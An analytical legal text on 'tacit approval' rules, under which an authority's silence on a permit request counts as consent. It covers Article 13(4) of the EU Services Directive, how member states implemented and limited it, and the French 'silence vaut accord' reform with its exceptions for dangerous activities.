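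A 2015 Dutch case in the guide shows how the Court tests an overriding reason under other parts of the directive. An operator could get a permit to rent out rooms for window prostitution only if he could communicate with the prostitutes in a language they understood. The Court accepted the condition's purpose of preventing crimes connected with prostitution, then asked whether the condition served that purpose and went no further than necessary. It noted that any shared language would do and that the rule did not require great fluency. It also considered milder measures, but observed that an intermediary might interfere harmfully between the operator and the prostitutes, and that cameras would not necessarily reveal an offence in advance. It left the final assessment to the national court.

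Under Recital 56, states should always respect necessity and proportionality, so similar reasoning should apply to Article 13(4). A government would have to identify the harm that approval by silence might cause, show that its alternative would prevent that harm, and explain why a longer period or the single extension would not be enough. The last step should be manageable for a hazardous activity, because extra time does not protect anyone if nobody reviews the application. But that is also true of a harmless activity, so the government's argument must also rest on how serious and lasting the harm would be.

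An applicant may also face a state that has failed to introduce tacit approval or set any period for a decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (Third Chamber)* (2023) held that the duty in Article 12 to select impartially among candidates for scarce permits is precise and unconditional enough to have direct effect, so people can rely on it in national courts. The same argument is harder to make for Article 13(4), because the state chooses the period and any exceptions, and without a period the authority has no deadline to miss.

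Article 13(4) of the directive thus sets a test for exceptions but does not list any activity, hazard class or type of permit for which silence must not mean approval. Article 14, by contrast, lists requirements that states may never impose, such as a nationality condition, and the Court held in 2015 that these cannot be justified. Each government had to apply the Article 13(4) test to its own permits, and two governments could reach opposite results for the same activity.

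## How EU governments applied Article 13 and limited it

Member states had three years to go through their permits, set the periods and choose the exceptions. Much depended on individual ministries and, in some countries, on regions and town councils. The European Commission reviewed the results in 2011 and 2012, but only the 2012 review covered tacit approval.

### A peer review that left silence out

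In the 2011 review, known as the mutual evaluation, governments examined each other's rules for service businesses. It involved 30 countries (the 27 EU members at the time plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) and close to 35,000 requirements, according to the European Commission's *Towards a better functioning Single Market for services* (2011).

The European Commission's *On the process of mutual evaluation of the Services Directive* (2011) describes the procedure. Each government first listed its requirements and judged whether they were justified. The department responsible for a law generally reviewed it, so a tourism ministry would assess tourism rules. Six groups of five countries then compared their rules in early 2010, and all 30 met seven times between March and October. The countries had agreed that the exercise would not rank or shame any of them.

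The governments discussed which services needed a permit, along with restrictions such as fixed prices, limits on the number of providers and rules for businesses from abroad. The exercise did not cover Article 13, so a government might have to explain to the other 29 why driving schools needed a permit, but not why an unanswered application from one should count as refused.

Some governments had meanwhile abolished permits, so the question of what an authority's silence meant no longer arose. Italy reported a general principle that a business could start after filing a simple declaration, in all but exceptional cases. Hungary did the same for individual entrepreneurs, who had previously needed a multi-step authorisation. Such schemes go further than tacit approval, which gives the authority a period in which to refuse before the business opens. Under a declaration scheme, the state relies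 on inspections afterwards.

### What the Commission found in 2012

The European Commission's staff paper *Detailed information on the implementation of Directive 2006/123/EC on services* (June 2012) covers tacit approval in all 27 member states. It draws on the laws that governments had notified, the mutual evaluation and outside studies. Most states had put tacit approval into a general law, but these laws differed in how they affected permits whose own legislation had no rule on an authority's silence.

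| Design | Examples | Effect of silence if the law on a permit does not mention it |
|---|---|---|
| General rule that other laws can exclude | Estonia, Finland, Ireland, Latvia | Approval |
| General rule with a list of exceptions | Italy, Luxembourg | Approval, unless an exception covers the permit |
| General principle that other laws must adopt | Austria, Belgium, Czech Republic, Germany, Romania, Slovakia | No approval |
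| No general rule | Denmark, France, Sweden | No approval |

The design matters most for permits that the legislature overlooked. In Estonia, tacit approval applies to such a permit unless parliament excludes it, so something dangerous could be approved tacitly. In Austria, tacit approval applies only if the legislature provides for it, so harmless businesses could have to wait.

The staff paper's country summaries raise concerns about tacit approval in 16 of the 27 states. Most of the criticism is general. Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland and several others had to ensure that they limited exceptions to "duly justified" matters, but the summaries seldom identify an exception that fails this test. The criticism of Poland was more basic, because Polish law lacked clear and binding time limits for decisions, so there might be no deadline to trigger tacit approval.

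Italy received the most specific criticism. Its national exceptions did not always rest on overriding reasons of public interest, and its regions had added several unjustified ones, particularly for ski schools and instructors, hotels and guest houses, large shops, and trade in public areas. A bad ski instructor can get someone hurt, so the criticism of the ski school exceptions suggests that the Commission did not accept every physical risk as a ground for ruling out tacit approval, though the summary gives no reasons.

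Other countries' exceptions varied widely in how closely they related to danger. Luxembourg excluded the arms trade, waste management and, in general, permits that protect the environment. The Czech Republic excluded zoos and the restoration of historical monuments. These choices fit the Commission handbook's emphasis on lasting harm. For example, a restorer who ruins a medieval fresco cannot undo the damage. Slovakia appeared to exclude mining practitioners and construction engineers from tacit approval, but also patent agents, interpreters and translators. A bad translation can cause harm, but someone can usually correct it. The Commission asked Slovakia to review its justification.

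Governments and the Commission were far from a common standard on construction. Portugal made tacit approval its general rule and kept exceptions in construction and education, which the Commission said "may be justified". Sweden seemed to have deliberately excluded the whole construction sector, and the Commission told it to limit its exceptions. The Commission made similar criticisms of Denmark, partly over construction. It may have been responding to how much each country exempted, since Portugal started from a general rule and the other two did not. But the paper does not specify which construction permits are dangerous enough to need an explicit decision, so a government could not have used it to decide which ones to exempt.

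The Commission was firmer in the policy document it published on the same day, *On the implementation of the Services Directive* (2012). There it criticised a number of states for applying tacit approval only to a limited extent and "with too many exceptions". It listed tacit approval among the directive's unequivocal obligations and promised a "zero tolerance" policy, with infringement procedures where necessary. The obligation was fairly clear for a state with no general rule, such as Denmark, but much less clear for a state that had a general rule and disagreed with the Commission about an exception, because Article 13(4) allows exceptions without listing them.

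The Commission also made an economic argument, estimating that the measures states had taken to implement the directive would eventually add about 0.8% to EU GDP. In the European Commission staff paper, economists gave each restriction a value of 1 if a state had kept it, 0.8 if the state had made it less strict, and 0 if the state had abolished it. Introducing tacit approval was one of several changes that could count as making a restriction less strict. The 20% reduction was an assumption, and the paper gives no separate figure for the benefits of tacit approval. The model estimated effects on trade, foreign investment and productivity, so it could not measure the harm done by any business that opened because an authority missed a deadline.

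### Italy, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain

Italy had made tacit approval a general principle of administrative law before it implemented the directive. Article 20 of its administrative procedure law, Law 241 of 1990, excludes whole fields of public interest, including the environment, health, public safety, national defence, and cultural heritage. It also excludes cases in which EU law requires a formal decision. These exclusions protect the public even if the legislature never considers a particular permit, but they leave room for dispute about which permits fall within a field such as public safety.

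The European Commission found a further problem in Italy, where regions regulate many service sectors and did not systematically provide for tacit approval. National law should have prevailed over conflicting regional rules, but only a court could set those rules aside, and only after the event. A hotel owner whose application went unanswered might therefore need a lawsuit to find out whether the hotel could legally open, which removes much of the advantage of tacit approval.

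Germany put tacit approval into its federal Administrative Procedures Act, but it applies only where a specific law provides for it. The federal Trade and Crafts Act did so. Other laws ruled it out, for instance for organisations seeking recognition as testing, inspection or certification bodies in construction. That exception makes sense because an incompetent inspection body, approved through a missed deadline, could pass many unsafe buildings before anyone noticed. This would affect far more people than mistakenly granting one builder a permit. Some German states also allowed tacit approval in areas where others did not. The Commission did not say whether local conditions explained the differences.

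In the Netherlands, a tacit approval takes effect on the third day after the deadline. The Commission raises no concern about tacit approval in its country summary for the Netherlands. Under the Dutch General Administrative Law Act, the authority can still add conditions to a tacit approval, or withdraw it, if this is necessary to prevent serious consequences for the public interest. It could use this power in the case of the unsafe climbing wall, whose operator gained approval because the authority was late. The authority does not have to show that the approval was unlawful, whereas a French authority had to do so under the law of 2000. The power is useful only if someone discovers the danger, and an authority that has lost the file is unlikely to discover it.

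The Netherlands later abandoned tacit approval for the combined permits that cover building and environmental activities. Before the Environment and Planning Act took effect on 1 January 2024, an applicant could get a building permit by default if the authority missed its deadline under the ordinary eight-week procedure. Now an applicant who gets no answer can notify the authority that it is late and claim a penalty payment if it still does not decide. This puts pressure on officials without letting any project go ahead unexamined, though the applicant still has to wait.

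Spain came closest to what the Commission wanted. Tacit approval applied generally there before the directive, and Spain strengthened it afterwards. The Commission concluded that Spain seemed to have implemented Article 13(4) correctly. Spain had also replaced many permits with prior declarations, particularly in tourism and crafts, so fewer applications could go unanswered.

### Britain, where councils chose the exceptions

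The United Kingdom copied Article 13 closely, including its test for exceptions, in regulation 19 of *The Provision of Services Regulations 2009* (2009). However, the British text refers to a failure to process the application, rather than the lack of a response. This makes it harder for an official to avoid tacit approval by writing that a file is under review, because such a letter is a response but does not process the application.

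Regulation 19 contains no list of exceptions, and local councils drew up their own. The City of York Council's *EU Service Directive* (2014) records that on 30 September 2014, almost five years after the directive's deadline, the cabinet member for homes and safer communities agreed a list of permissions, licences and consents that would be exempt from tacit approval. The council had planned to decide in May, then June, then July, and said it postponed the decision the last time because it needed to do more work to understand the impact. Until the list took effect on 3 October, an unanswered application for one of those licences could have counted as approved, unless other legislation already provided otherwise.

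Ealing Council's *EU Services Directive Tacit Authorisation Policy* also lists the categories of licence for which the council's silence does not mean consent. *Tacit consent*, from the London borough of Hillingdon, instead excludes any application that could affect public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment. If the council is late in deciding such an application, the applicant must contact it before starting to operate.

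Hillingdon's rule is easy to write and covers new kinds of hazard without an amendment. But it leaves the applicant to judge whether the exception to tacit approval applies. A café owner serves food, which could affect public health, and runs a kitchen, which could affect public safety. If read broadly, the rule covers almost any business that receives customers, and tacit approval would apply only to trivial permits. The European Commission said in 2012 that states should not apply exceptions case by case. A list like York's meets that requirement better, because an applicant can look up the licence and see whether silence counts as approval.

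The Commission's 2012 summary for the United Kingdom does not criticise the country's use of tacit approval, but this is little evidence of how many exceptions councils made. The national regulation repeated the directive's test, and a review based mainly on the laws that governments had notified could easily miss decisions made by individual councils.

British law otherwise makes little use of tacit approval. For a seminar of judges in Riga, ACA-Europe, an association of Europe's supreme administrative courts, collected answers about official silence from the United Kingdom in *The judge and inert administration. Administrative discretionary power* (2023). According to the British answers, silence more commonly means refusal, and no general time limit applies to public authorities. If a statute sets no deadline, an authority usually has to decide within a reasonable time, and a court may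 take the authority's lack of resources into account. Besides going to court, an applicant can complain to an ombudsman.

In English town planning, a tacit refusal can lead to a proper examination. If a local authority does not decide on a planning application in time, the applicant may treat it as refused and appeal to the responsible minister. The minister then decides the application, and a court can review that decision. Unlike the French claimant of 1909, who could only ask a court to annul a refusal that nobody had made, the English applicant gets a second official to consider the project.

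Britain also lets existing permissions continue while an authority has yet to respond. If the owner of a sex shop applies to renew its licence before it expires, the licence remains valid until the authority decides or the owner withdraws the application. This is less risky than tacitly approving a business that no official has examined, because an authority has already granted the licence once. The risk grows if the business has changed since its last review.

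The British answers report no particular problems with Article 13(4), and the rule was still in force in 2023, after the United Kingdom had left the EU. This is weak evidence that tacit approval works well, because a rule that seldom applies, or that leaves no record when it does, would produce few complaints even if it worked badly. The courts had too little data even to say why authorities miss deadlines, and in the examples in the answers, applicants receive no confirmation of a tacit approval.

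### Silence in renewable energy permits

The EU used tacit approval again when it revised its Renewable Energy Directive in 2023, with narrower limits written into the legislation. The revision, Directive 2023/2413, was meant to speed up permits for wind, solar and other renewable projects. It requires member states to designate "renewables acceleration areas", where they do not expect such projects to have significant environmental effects.

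A large energy project in one of these areas may need opinions or consents from several authorities before the final permit. If one of them does not reply in time, that intermediate step counts as approved under the directive. This rule does not apply if the project needs an environmental impact assessment, or if tacit approval does not exist in the country's legal system. The final decision on the permit must always be explicit.

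Excluding projects that need an assessment is consistent with the 2001 judgment on Belgium's tacit permits. Requiring an explicit final decision also ensures that at least one authority takes responsibility for the whole project, but not that every specialist has looked at it. If a water authority misses its deadline, the official who signs the permit may have no expert advice on the local groundwater, and may assume from the deemed approval that the experts saw no problem. An official who knows that the approval came from a missed deadline can at least ask the experts about the groundwater.

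For small solar installations, the directive treats the permit itself as granted if the authority does not reply to a complete application within one month. This applies to equipment with a capacity of up to 100 kilowatts, far more than a typical house needs, provided that it does not exceed the existing capacity of the connection to the local grid. An installer can check both limits without an official's judgement. The legislature thus accepted full tacit approval where it could define the low-risk cases in advance with two numbers. For larger projects, silence counts as approval only for the steps before the final decision.

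In 2012, the Commission told Denmark to adopt a general rule of tacit approval for services. The 2023 directive, by contrast, exempts countries without such a rule from applying tacit approval to the intermediate steps.

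## France reverses its rule in 2013

France had no general rule of tacit approval when the European Commission reviewed the practice in June 2012. By the end of 2013 it had adopted one that went well beyond the Services Directive, covering requests from the public in general and not only permits for service businesses. Portelli and Sueur give the examples of enrolling at a university, fishing under a special permit and having a child repeat a school year.

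### An amendment on the morning of the debate

President François Hollande announced a "choc de simplification", a campaign to cut red tape, on 28 March 2013. On 16 May he said at a press conference that an authority's silence would in future count as acceptance. A month later his government introduced a bill on dealings between citizens and officials, but it did not include the new rule. In the bill, the government mostly asked parliament for permission to legislate by ordinance, a procedure in which ministers write rules that would normally need a statute and parliament ratifies them later. The subjects planned for ordinances included applications by email and a code of administrative procedure.

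The government proposed the rule on silence in an amendment on 16 July, the day the upper house debated the bill. According to the Sénat's verbatim record, the *Compte rendu intégral* (2013), the Green senator Hélène Lipietz complained that members had received the two-page text only that morning and said her group could not vote for it for that reason alone. Jean-Claude Requier supported the aim but objected that the amendment came without an impact study, which the government must normally attach to its bills. He asked whether offices had enough staff to examine requests in time, particularly the town halls that handle planning documents. Christian Favier also welcomed the rule but insisted that no approval should result from a backlog.

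Portelli, who steered the bill through the Sénat and later co-wrote the 2015 review, told the chamber that his committee had asked the government to add the rule. He said the new law might otherwise have been obsolete within six months. So the amendment was less of a surprise than Lipietz suggested, but parliament still voted before anyone had worked out which procedures the rule would reverse. The Conseil d'État's guidance to ministries on how to work this out dates from 30 January 2014, eleven weeks after the law.

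The Sénat passed the bill the same day. In the Assemblée nationale, Fourage (2013) argued in *Rapport sur le projet de loi (n° 1276)* that the rule that silence meant refusal tempted officials to do nothing until the period ran out, whereas tacit approval penalises inaction. Fourage called the reversal an administrative and even a cultural revolution, but his committee made only drafting changes to the article.

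Nobody referred the law of 12 November 2013 to the Constitutional Council, according to *Le silence de l'administration française* (Monot-Fouletier, 2015). The Council therefore did not consider whether ordinary people could follow such a complicated rule, although it treats the intelligibility of statutes as a constitutional objective.

The Sénat law committee's *L'administration au service des usagers* (2021) names the Services Directive as an inspiration for the reform, and Monot-Fouletier calls its influence obvious. But the directive can't explain how broad the reform was, because it did not require governments to change anything about school places or fishing. Marylise Lebranchu, the minister who presented the amendment, argued that the reform would help public and private development projects and make officials respond faster.

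The government gave itself time to write the decrees and reorganise its offices. The rule took effect on 12 November 2014 for the state and its administrative agencies, and a year later for local authorities, social security bodies and other organisations that run an administrative public service. Lebranchu promised that a working group of members of parliament and local officials' associations would identify the local procedures concerned.

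### How the two months run

The 2013 law rewrote part of the law of 12 April 2000. An ordinance of October 2015 then moved the rules into a new code on relations between the public and the administration. Under Article L. 231-1 of that code, an authority that stays silent on a request for two months has accepted it. The two-month period applies unless a decree or special legislation sets a different one.

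The period for a tacit approval starts only when the competent authority receives the request, while the period for a tacit refusal starts when any authority receives it. Suppose a town hall receives a request on 2 March that should have gone to the prefect, and forwards it on 20 April. The applicant can treat the request as refused in early May if silence means refusal, but has to wait until about 20 June if silence means approval.

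Monot-Fouletier explains the difference by noting that an approval creates rights, so the authority needs the full period to examine the request. The Sénat committee adds that if the period started at the wrong office, the right one could receive a request that had already been tacitly approved. This sensibly protects against accidental approvals, but it can leave the applicant waiting. An authority that receives a misdirected request must forward it and tell the applicant, yet Portelli and Sueur confirmed to their colleagues in 2015 that the law set no penalty for failing to do so. Portelli noted that the period would never start if a small town had no staff able to identify the right authority. Sueur suggested starting both periods when the first office receives the request.

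The rule on incomplete files is more favourable to applicants. If the authority tells an applicant that required information or documents are missing, the period runs only from the day it receives them. But Monot-Fouletier notes that the authority cannot use an incomplete file to avoid a tacit decision, because a decree of 2001 obliges it to ask for what it needs. The Services Directive leaves this point open. The French rule is fair to an applicant who made an honest mistake, but a project whose file lacks an important safety document could be approved through silence if no official has opened the file.

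An applicant also has to know which rule applies. The law therefore provides for a website under the Prime Minister that lists the procedures in which silence means acceptance, with the competent authority and the period for each. Monot-Fouletier finds this odd, since a legislature normally lists the exceptions and lets the general rule cover everything else. She also asks what an applicant should conclude if a procedure is missing from the list, and whether anyone could rely on the list in court.

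### Five exclusions

Some requests cannot sensibly be granted by silence because they need more than a yes or no. The Sénat committee regards this as an insurmountable weakness of tacit approval. An authority can tacitly approve a building permit because it is deciding whether the project complies with the rules. But a claimant does not receive money just because the authority stays silent. Silence also cannot resolve an open question about how the law applies to someone's situation, unless the applicant has proposed an answer for the authority to confirm.

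Article L. 231-4 deals with much of this problem. It lists five kinds of request for which silence does not mean acceptance:

| Exclusion | Example | Needs a decree? |
|---|---|---|
| The request is not for an individual decision | Asking for the withdrawal of a regulation | No |
| The request does not belong to a procedure laid down in legislation or regulations, or is a complaint or an administrative appeal | Asking an authority to reconsider its decision | No |
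| The request is financial, except in social security cases set by decree | Claiming compensation | No |
| Tacit approval would be incompatible with France's international and European commitments, national security, the protection of freedoms and constitutional principles, or public order | Applying for refugee status | Yes |
| The request concerns relations between an authority and its staff | A civil servant's promotion | No |

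The reform left the oldest uses of tacit refusal in place. The decree of 1864 dealt with appeals to ministers, and an unanswered administrative appeal still counts as rejected. The man who sued over his compensation claim in 1909 would also still receive a tacit refusal, however his claim was classified. Portelli and Sueur treat such claims as financial requests, while AP-HP's *Loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* (2013), by the legal department of the Paris public hospitals, associates them with complaints and appeals.

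According to Monot-Fouletier, the exclusion for requests outside any established procedure keeps out eccentric demands. Without it, someone could write to a ministry asking for a privilege that no law provides for, and receive it two months later because nobody took the letter seriously enough to reply.

The Sénat committee warns that the distinction between an individual decision and a regulation is not always clear. For example, silence can count as approval for a local sports association but not for a sports federation, because a federation's approval is regulatory. As an exception to the financial exclusion, health insurers can tacitly agree to reimburse some dental treatment and physiotherapy.

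### What the law did with dangerous activities

Lebranchu told the Sénat that the government would exclude sensitive or complex procedures that risked serious harm to safety, health or the environment. Article L. 231-4 mentions neither health nor the environment, and it refers to security only as national security and social security. The fourth exclusion can still cover many of the same risks. French law has long treated public safety and public health as parts of public order, the Charter for the Environment has had constitutional status since 2005, and France's European commitments include the directives under which the Court of Justice had ruled out tacit permits for pollution.

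However, the fourth exclusion applies only in cases that the government specifies by decree, after consulting the Conseil d'État. If ministries overlook a dangerous procedure and no special legislation covers it, then on the wording of the code two months of silence would count as approval. The legislature excluded promotions and compensation claims in the statute itself, so protecting the state's money requires no decree, but protecting the public depends on ministries identifying the dangerous procedures.

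Fourage was more worried about too many exceptions than too few. He warned against reading the Constitutional Council's 1995 ruling on cameras to mean that every activity touching a constitutional right needs an explicit decision, since the Council had never required even a permit in all such cases. He wanted to limit constitutional exceptions to procedures where only an explicit decision could guarantee the right. This resembles the narrower reading of Article 13(4) of the Services Directive, under which a public interest has to justify the exception as well as the permit requirement.

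### Two powers for the government

Article L. 231-5 lets the government make further exceptions by decree because of the subject of a decision or for reasons of "good administration". The decree must go to the Conseil d'État for advice and then to the Council of Ministers, the cabinet meeting chaired by the President. This extra step makes an exception more visible within the government, but the grounds are very loose. When Portelli presented the 2015 review, he said the term "good administration" was vague. Monot-Fouletier objects that the executive can use this power whenever it finds it convenient.

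The power also fits poorly with the Services Directive, which allows an exception for a permit it covers only if there is an overriding reason relating to the public interest. Administrative convenience is not on the directive's list of such reasons. France could lawfully use "good administration" to exempt a request about schooling, but it would need a better justification to exempt a permit to open a shop.

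Under Article L. 231-6, the government can set a period other than two months for tacit approvals or refusals if a procedure is urgent or complex. Monot-Fouletier notes that the courts check whether the urgency or complexity is real. She gives the example of a request for a hunting permit, which counts as refused after one month. By July 2015, the periods for tacit approval ranged from two to twelve months.

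A longer period suits an activity that takes time to assess but poses little danger if it goes ahead unexamined. Portelli warned in the 2013 debate that officials might also use longer periods to get around the reform, or delay the start of the period. He also feared that exceptions would become so numerous that the principle would lose its force. The exceptions eventually outnumbered the procedures to which the principle applied.

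The code also sets only a default, and special legislation can give silence a different meaning, as it does for some environmental requests. Public services run on commercial lines fall outside the general rule, and Monot-Fouletier says that their silence counts as a refusal after four months.

### Proof of approval and warning to neighbours

The holder of a tacit approval has no document to show a bank, a customer or the police, so Article L. 232-3 requires the authority to issue a certificate on request. The law of 2000 already provided for this. The certificate only proves the approval, so the applicant's rights do not depend on receiving one. But the applicant has to request it from the same authority that failed to answer the application. The acknowledgement of receipt is also worth keeping. Authorities must send one but, according to Portelli and Sueur, sometimes do so only when asked.

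People other than the applicant may not know a tacit approval exists. The Sénat committee considers this serious because officials review permits partly to protect public order, the environment and the rights of others. The legislature addressed the problem in Article L. 232-2, which requires an authority to publish the request itself, online if appropriate, when it would have to publicise an explicit approval. The notice gives the date on which the request will count as accepted if the authority has made no explicit decision.

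This has an advantage over publishing a decision once it has been made, because neighbours who see the notice can write to the authority while it can still refuse, and they know when to check again. The Sénat's *Projet de loi habilitant le Gouvernement à simplifier les relations entre l'administration* (2013), which the upper house passed on 16 July, already contained this rule.

Monot-Fouletier doubts that the duty to publish will work well. The Prime Minister's circular of 12 November 2014 repeated the duty but did not specify how soon the notice had to appear or whether it had to reproduce the whole request. An authority could therefore comply by posting a brief line a few days before the deadline. A more basic weakness is that the duty falls on the office handling the request, so if that office has lost the file, it will neither answer the applicant nor warn the neighbours.

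### Undoing a tacit approval

Article L. 242-1 of the code allows an authority that discovers its mistake to withdraw a decision that creates rights, such as an approval, whether explicit or tacit, but only if the decision is unlawful and the authority acts within four months of it. The four-month limit has applied since June 2016, replacing the two months that the law of 2000 generally allowed. In the example of the misdirected letter, the prefect could withdraw an unlawful approval until about 20 October.

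Under the code, the authority can withdraw an approval obtained by fraud at any time. It can also end an approval that depends on a condition the holder no longer meets. Neither rule helps if an honest applicant submitted a complete description of a dangerous project and nobody read it. Once the four-month limit for withdrawal has passed, the authority would need to rely on whatever inspection or safety powers it has under other laws.

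Withdrawal is also the main answer to the objection that a lost application can succeed where an identical one was refused. If the law required refusal, the approval was unlawful, and the authority can withdraw it within four months. But many decisions involve judgement, and the authority may have been free to approve or refuse both applications. In that case it has no legal ground for withdrawal, and the applicant whose file was lost keeps an approval that the other was denied.

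Monot-Fouletier warns more broadly that a lawful tacit approval can still harm the public interest, leaving the authority bound by a choice it never made. Dutch law avoids this by letting the authority withdraw a tacit approval to prevent serious consequences for the public interest. The French code gives more weight to the applicant's security. That is reasonable for most requests, since people spend money and make plans based on an approval, but it increases the need to exclude hazardous procedures from tacit approval beforehand.

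### Private requests and the general interest

Her main objection is that the reform changed the purpose of the silence rule. Silence was originally treated as refusal so that the applicant could go to court. Treating it as approval satisfies the applicant's private interest before anyone has considered the general interest, which is the reason a public authority makes the decision. She notes that nearly all the exceptions rest on the general interest, as if the legislature had recognised the danger.

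She also doubts that applicants needed the change. Since 1995, French administrative courts have been able to annul a tacit refusal and order the authority to examine the request again by a set date, with a financial penalty if necessary. Applicants can therefore get a real examination without tacit approval. This works well for a company with a large project and a lawyer, but less well for a parent asking for a change of school, because the school year may be over before the court rules.

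The government's supporters expected tacit approval to improve examinations without lawsuits. Portelli argued that the risk of unlawful approvals would make officials act. Monot-Fouletier fears that it may lead them to refuse instead. An official short of time can prevent a tacit approval by sending an explicit refusal, which is easier to reverse later than an approval. The applicant would then be no better off than under the old rule, and the courts might have more cases. To discourage bad habits, the Prime Minister's circular asked authorities to examine every file and answer explicitly as often as they could.

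The harshest critic was the law professor Bertrand Seiller, whom Monot-Fouletier quotes. He accused the legislature of openly lying to citizens when it told them that silence would now generally mean acceptance. Yet the title of his article calls it fortunate that the exceptions defeat the rule, so he did not want the promise kept in full. Claire Landais, the government's secretary general, later replied to the Sénat committee that parliament had never intended to apply tacit approval uniformly. She said it had set a principle to encourage simplification where it applied, with exceptions that the courts could review. The exclusions were in the amendment from its first draft, which supports her account. But Hollande's announcement had been much simpler, and many people who heard it could reasonably have expected an unanswered request to succeed.

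## The French exceptions for health, safety and the environment

By November 2014 every French ministry had to know what its silence would mean for each kind of request it handled. In July 2015 Portelli and Sueur counted about 3,600 state procedures and found that silence meant approval in a third of them.

| Effect of silence | Period or reason | Procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | After two months | 730 |
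| Approval | After a longer period | 470 |
| Refusal | Tacit approval would conflict with international or European commitments, national security, freedoms and constitutional principles, or public order | 1,800 |
| Refusal | Subject of the decision, or good administration | 600 |
| **Total** | | **3,600** |

The number of tacit approvals had tripled from about 400, according to the two senators' own figures, though they call this a fourfold increase. Half of all the procedures fell under the fourth exclusion in the law, which requires a decree, and a sixth fell under the government's looser power to make exceptions.

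The figures count procedures, not applications. A permit to own a gun and approval for a shipment of plutonium each count once, although far more people apply for the first. The table therefore can't show how often an applicant encounters an exception. It also can't show how many of the 2,400 procedures where silence means refusal protect anyone from harm, which depends on what the ministries put on their lists.

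### Blocks or a census

On 30 January 2014 the Conseil d'État gave the ministries a report on how to sort their procedures. It proposed applying tacit approval by "blocks of competence", which would have settled the effect of silence for a whole field at once. The government did not follow this advice. Portelli mentioned the proposal when he presented the 2015 review, after asking whether every member of the public was now supposed to read all 42 decrees.

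In the senators' example, a parent has four rules to remember, where a single block for education would have meant one. A request to move a child to another school in the middle of a cycle of study is approved after two months of silence, and a request for a school outside the family's catchment area is approved after three. An application to the selective classes that prepare students for the elite colleges is rejected after two months of silence, and one for a room in a university residence is rejected after eight.

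Excluding whole fields from tacit approval, as Italy does, would have protected the public if a ministry overlooked a permit for a dangerous activity. But most fields contain both dangerous and harmless procedures. Nuclear energy would have been easy to exclude as a whole, since silence could mean refusal throughout the field. A single rule for everything the environment ministry handles would have meant either tacitly approving pipelines or making people wait for minor permits.

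Instead, the government had each ministry go through its procedures one by one. The agriculture ministry published its results as a table, *Document d'information présentant les différentes demandes recensées*, with the current and future effect of silence for every type of request. The environment ministry and its agencies reviewed more than 500 decisions. According to a note on Vie publique, the government's public information site, the exceptions came in separate drafts: one for the fourth exclusion, one for good administration and the subject of the decision, and one for periods other than two months.

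A contributor to the environment ministry's public consultation objected to this division. According to the summary by the Ministère de l’écologie, this person wanted a single decree listing the requests that silence would approve, to prevent oversights and lawsuits. If silence meant refusal for everything else, a procedure left off the list by mistake would still have needed explicit approval. Parliament had chosen the opposite default, so the objection was a good one, but the ministry still published three decrees.

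Most of the decrees date from 23 October 2014 and appeared in the official journal on 1 November, eleven days before the rule took effect. The legal department of the Paris hospitals (AP-HP) listed them by ministry in *Décrets d’application de la loi n° 2013-1005 du 12 novembre 2013* (2014). Its list also has 42 decrees, but only 28 contain exceptions to tacit approval. Another 13 change only the period after which silence approves a request, and one allows ministries to update older regulations. The reader Portelli imagined would have needed only the 28, but would first have had to find out which they were. The senators asked the government to publish a single list of the procedures in which silence means refusal, to go with the website that already listed those in which it means approval.

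A second round of exceptions followed in 2015, when the rule began to apply to local authorities and other bodies, a year after it first took effect. The government had by then identified about 690 procedures, 275 of them local. Ministère de l'intérieur's *Décret n° 2015-1459 du 10 novembre 2015* (2015) listed exceptions for local authorities two days before the rule applied to them. AP-HP's *Décret n° 2015-1450 du 10 novembre 2015* (2015) describes other decrees of the same date that set exceptions in the health sector. Two of them concern requests that doctors, dentists, pharmacists, midwives and physiotherapists make to their professional bodies, and rest on the fourth exclusion.

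### Dangerous activities that silence cannot approve

The environment ministry was then also responsible for energy and transport, so its list covers reactors, railways and rivers. The Ministère de l'écologie's *Relatif aux exceptions à l'application du principe « silence vaut accord »*, the consultation draft for the fourth exclusion, has more than 250 entries. The ministry's *Saisine rectificative au projet de décret* later corrected at least part of the annex, and the published decree has 233 entries, so some details may have changed. The table below takes the firearms entry from Portelli and Sueur and the others from the draft.

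| Request | Legal text | Silence means refusal after |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and keeping a firearm | Internal security code, L. 312-2 | 2 months |
| Importing, holding or using civil nuclear materials | Defence code, R. 1333-3 to R. 1333-10 | 6 months (3 for transport) |
| Starting up a nuclear installation | Decree 2007-1557, art. 20 | 1 year |
| Taking over a nuclear installation from another operator | Decree 2007-1557, art. 29 | 3 years |
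| Adding radioactive material to consumer goods or building materials, which is normally banned | Public health code, R. 1333-4 | 3 years |
| Using a radioactive source for longer than normally allowed | Public health code, R. 1333-52 | 6 months |
| Exporting radioactive waste or spent fuel within the EU | Environment code, R. 542-44 | 6 months |
| Registering a classified industrial site | Environment code, R. 512-46-19 | 5 months, extendable by 2 |
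| First approval for contained work with class 3 or 4 genetically modified organisms | Environment code, L. 532-3 | 90 days |
| Releasing genetically modified organisms for purposes other than sale | Environment code, L. 533-3 | 330 days |
| Placing genetically modified organisms on the market | Environment code, L. 533-5 | 345 days |
| Exempting a biocide from EU rules for national defence | Environment code, R. 522-1 | 6 months |
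| Building and operating a pipeline for gas, oil or chemicals | Environment code, L. 555-1 | 9 months |
| Opening mining works | Mining code, L. 162-3 to L. 162-9 | 1 year |
| Approving a tank that carries dangerous goods by rail | Order of 29 May 2009, art. 15 | 4 months |

A classified site is one that the law lists because it may pollute or endanger its surroundings. Registration is the middle tier of control, between a simple declaration and a full authorisation. A biocide is a product that kills pests or microbes, such as rat poison or disinfectant.

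The firearms exception rests on public order. Every other row comes under the fourth exclusion as a whole, because the environment ministry did not indicate whether it was relying on EU law, the constitution or public order for each one. This makes the list quick to write but hard to contest, because a pipeline company that thinks its permit should be open to tacit approval, for example, has no specific reason to argue against. The ministries of defence and the interior used the same ground for their lists, in the Ministère de la défense's *Décret n° 2014-1285* (2014) and the Ministère de l’intérieur's draft *Relatif aux exceptions à l’application du principe « silence vaut accord »*. The senators mention the approval of gun dealers and entry to highly sensitive defence zones as other requests that need an official's explicit approval.

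Unlike the other entries in the environment draft, one covers the authorisation of any project that needs an impact study, the opinion of the environmental authority and a public inquiry. This comes close to a general rule against approving environmentally significant projects by silence, and it fits the Court of Justice's 2001 ruling against Belgium. It also gives some protection against officials forgetting to update the list, since a new kind of plant that needs all three steps is covered without a new decree. For smaller projects, a developer may ask the authority whether an impact study is needed, and under the draft, 35 days without an answer does not exempt the developer from doing one.

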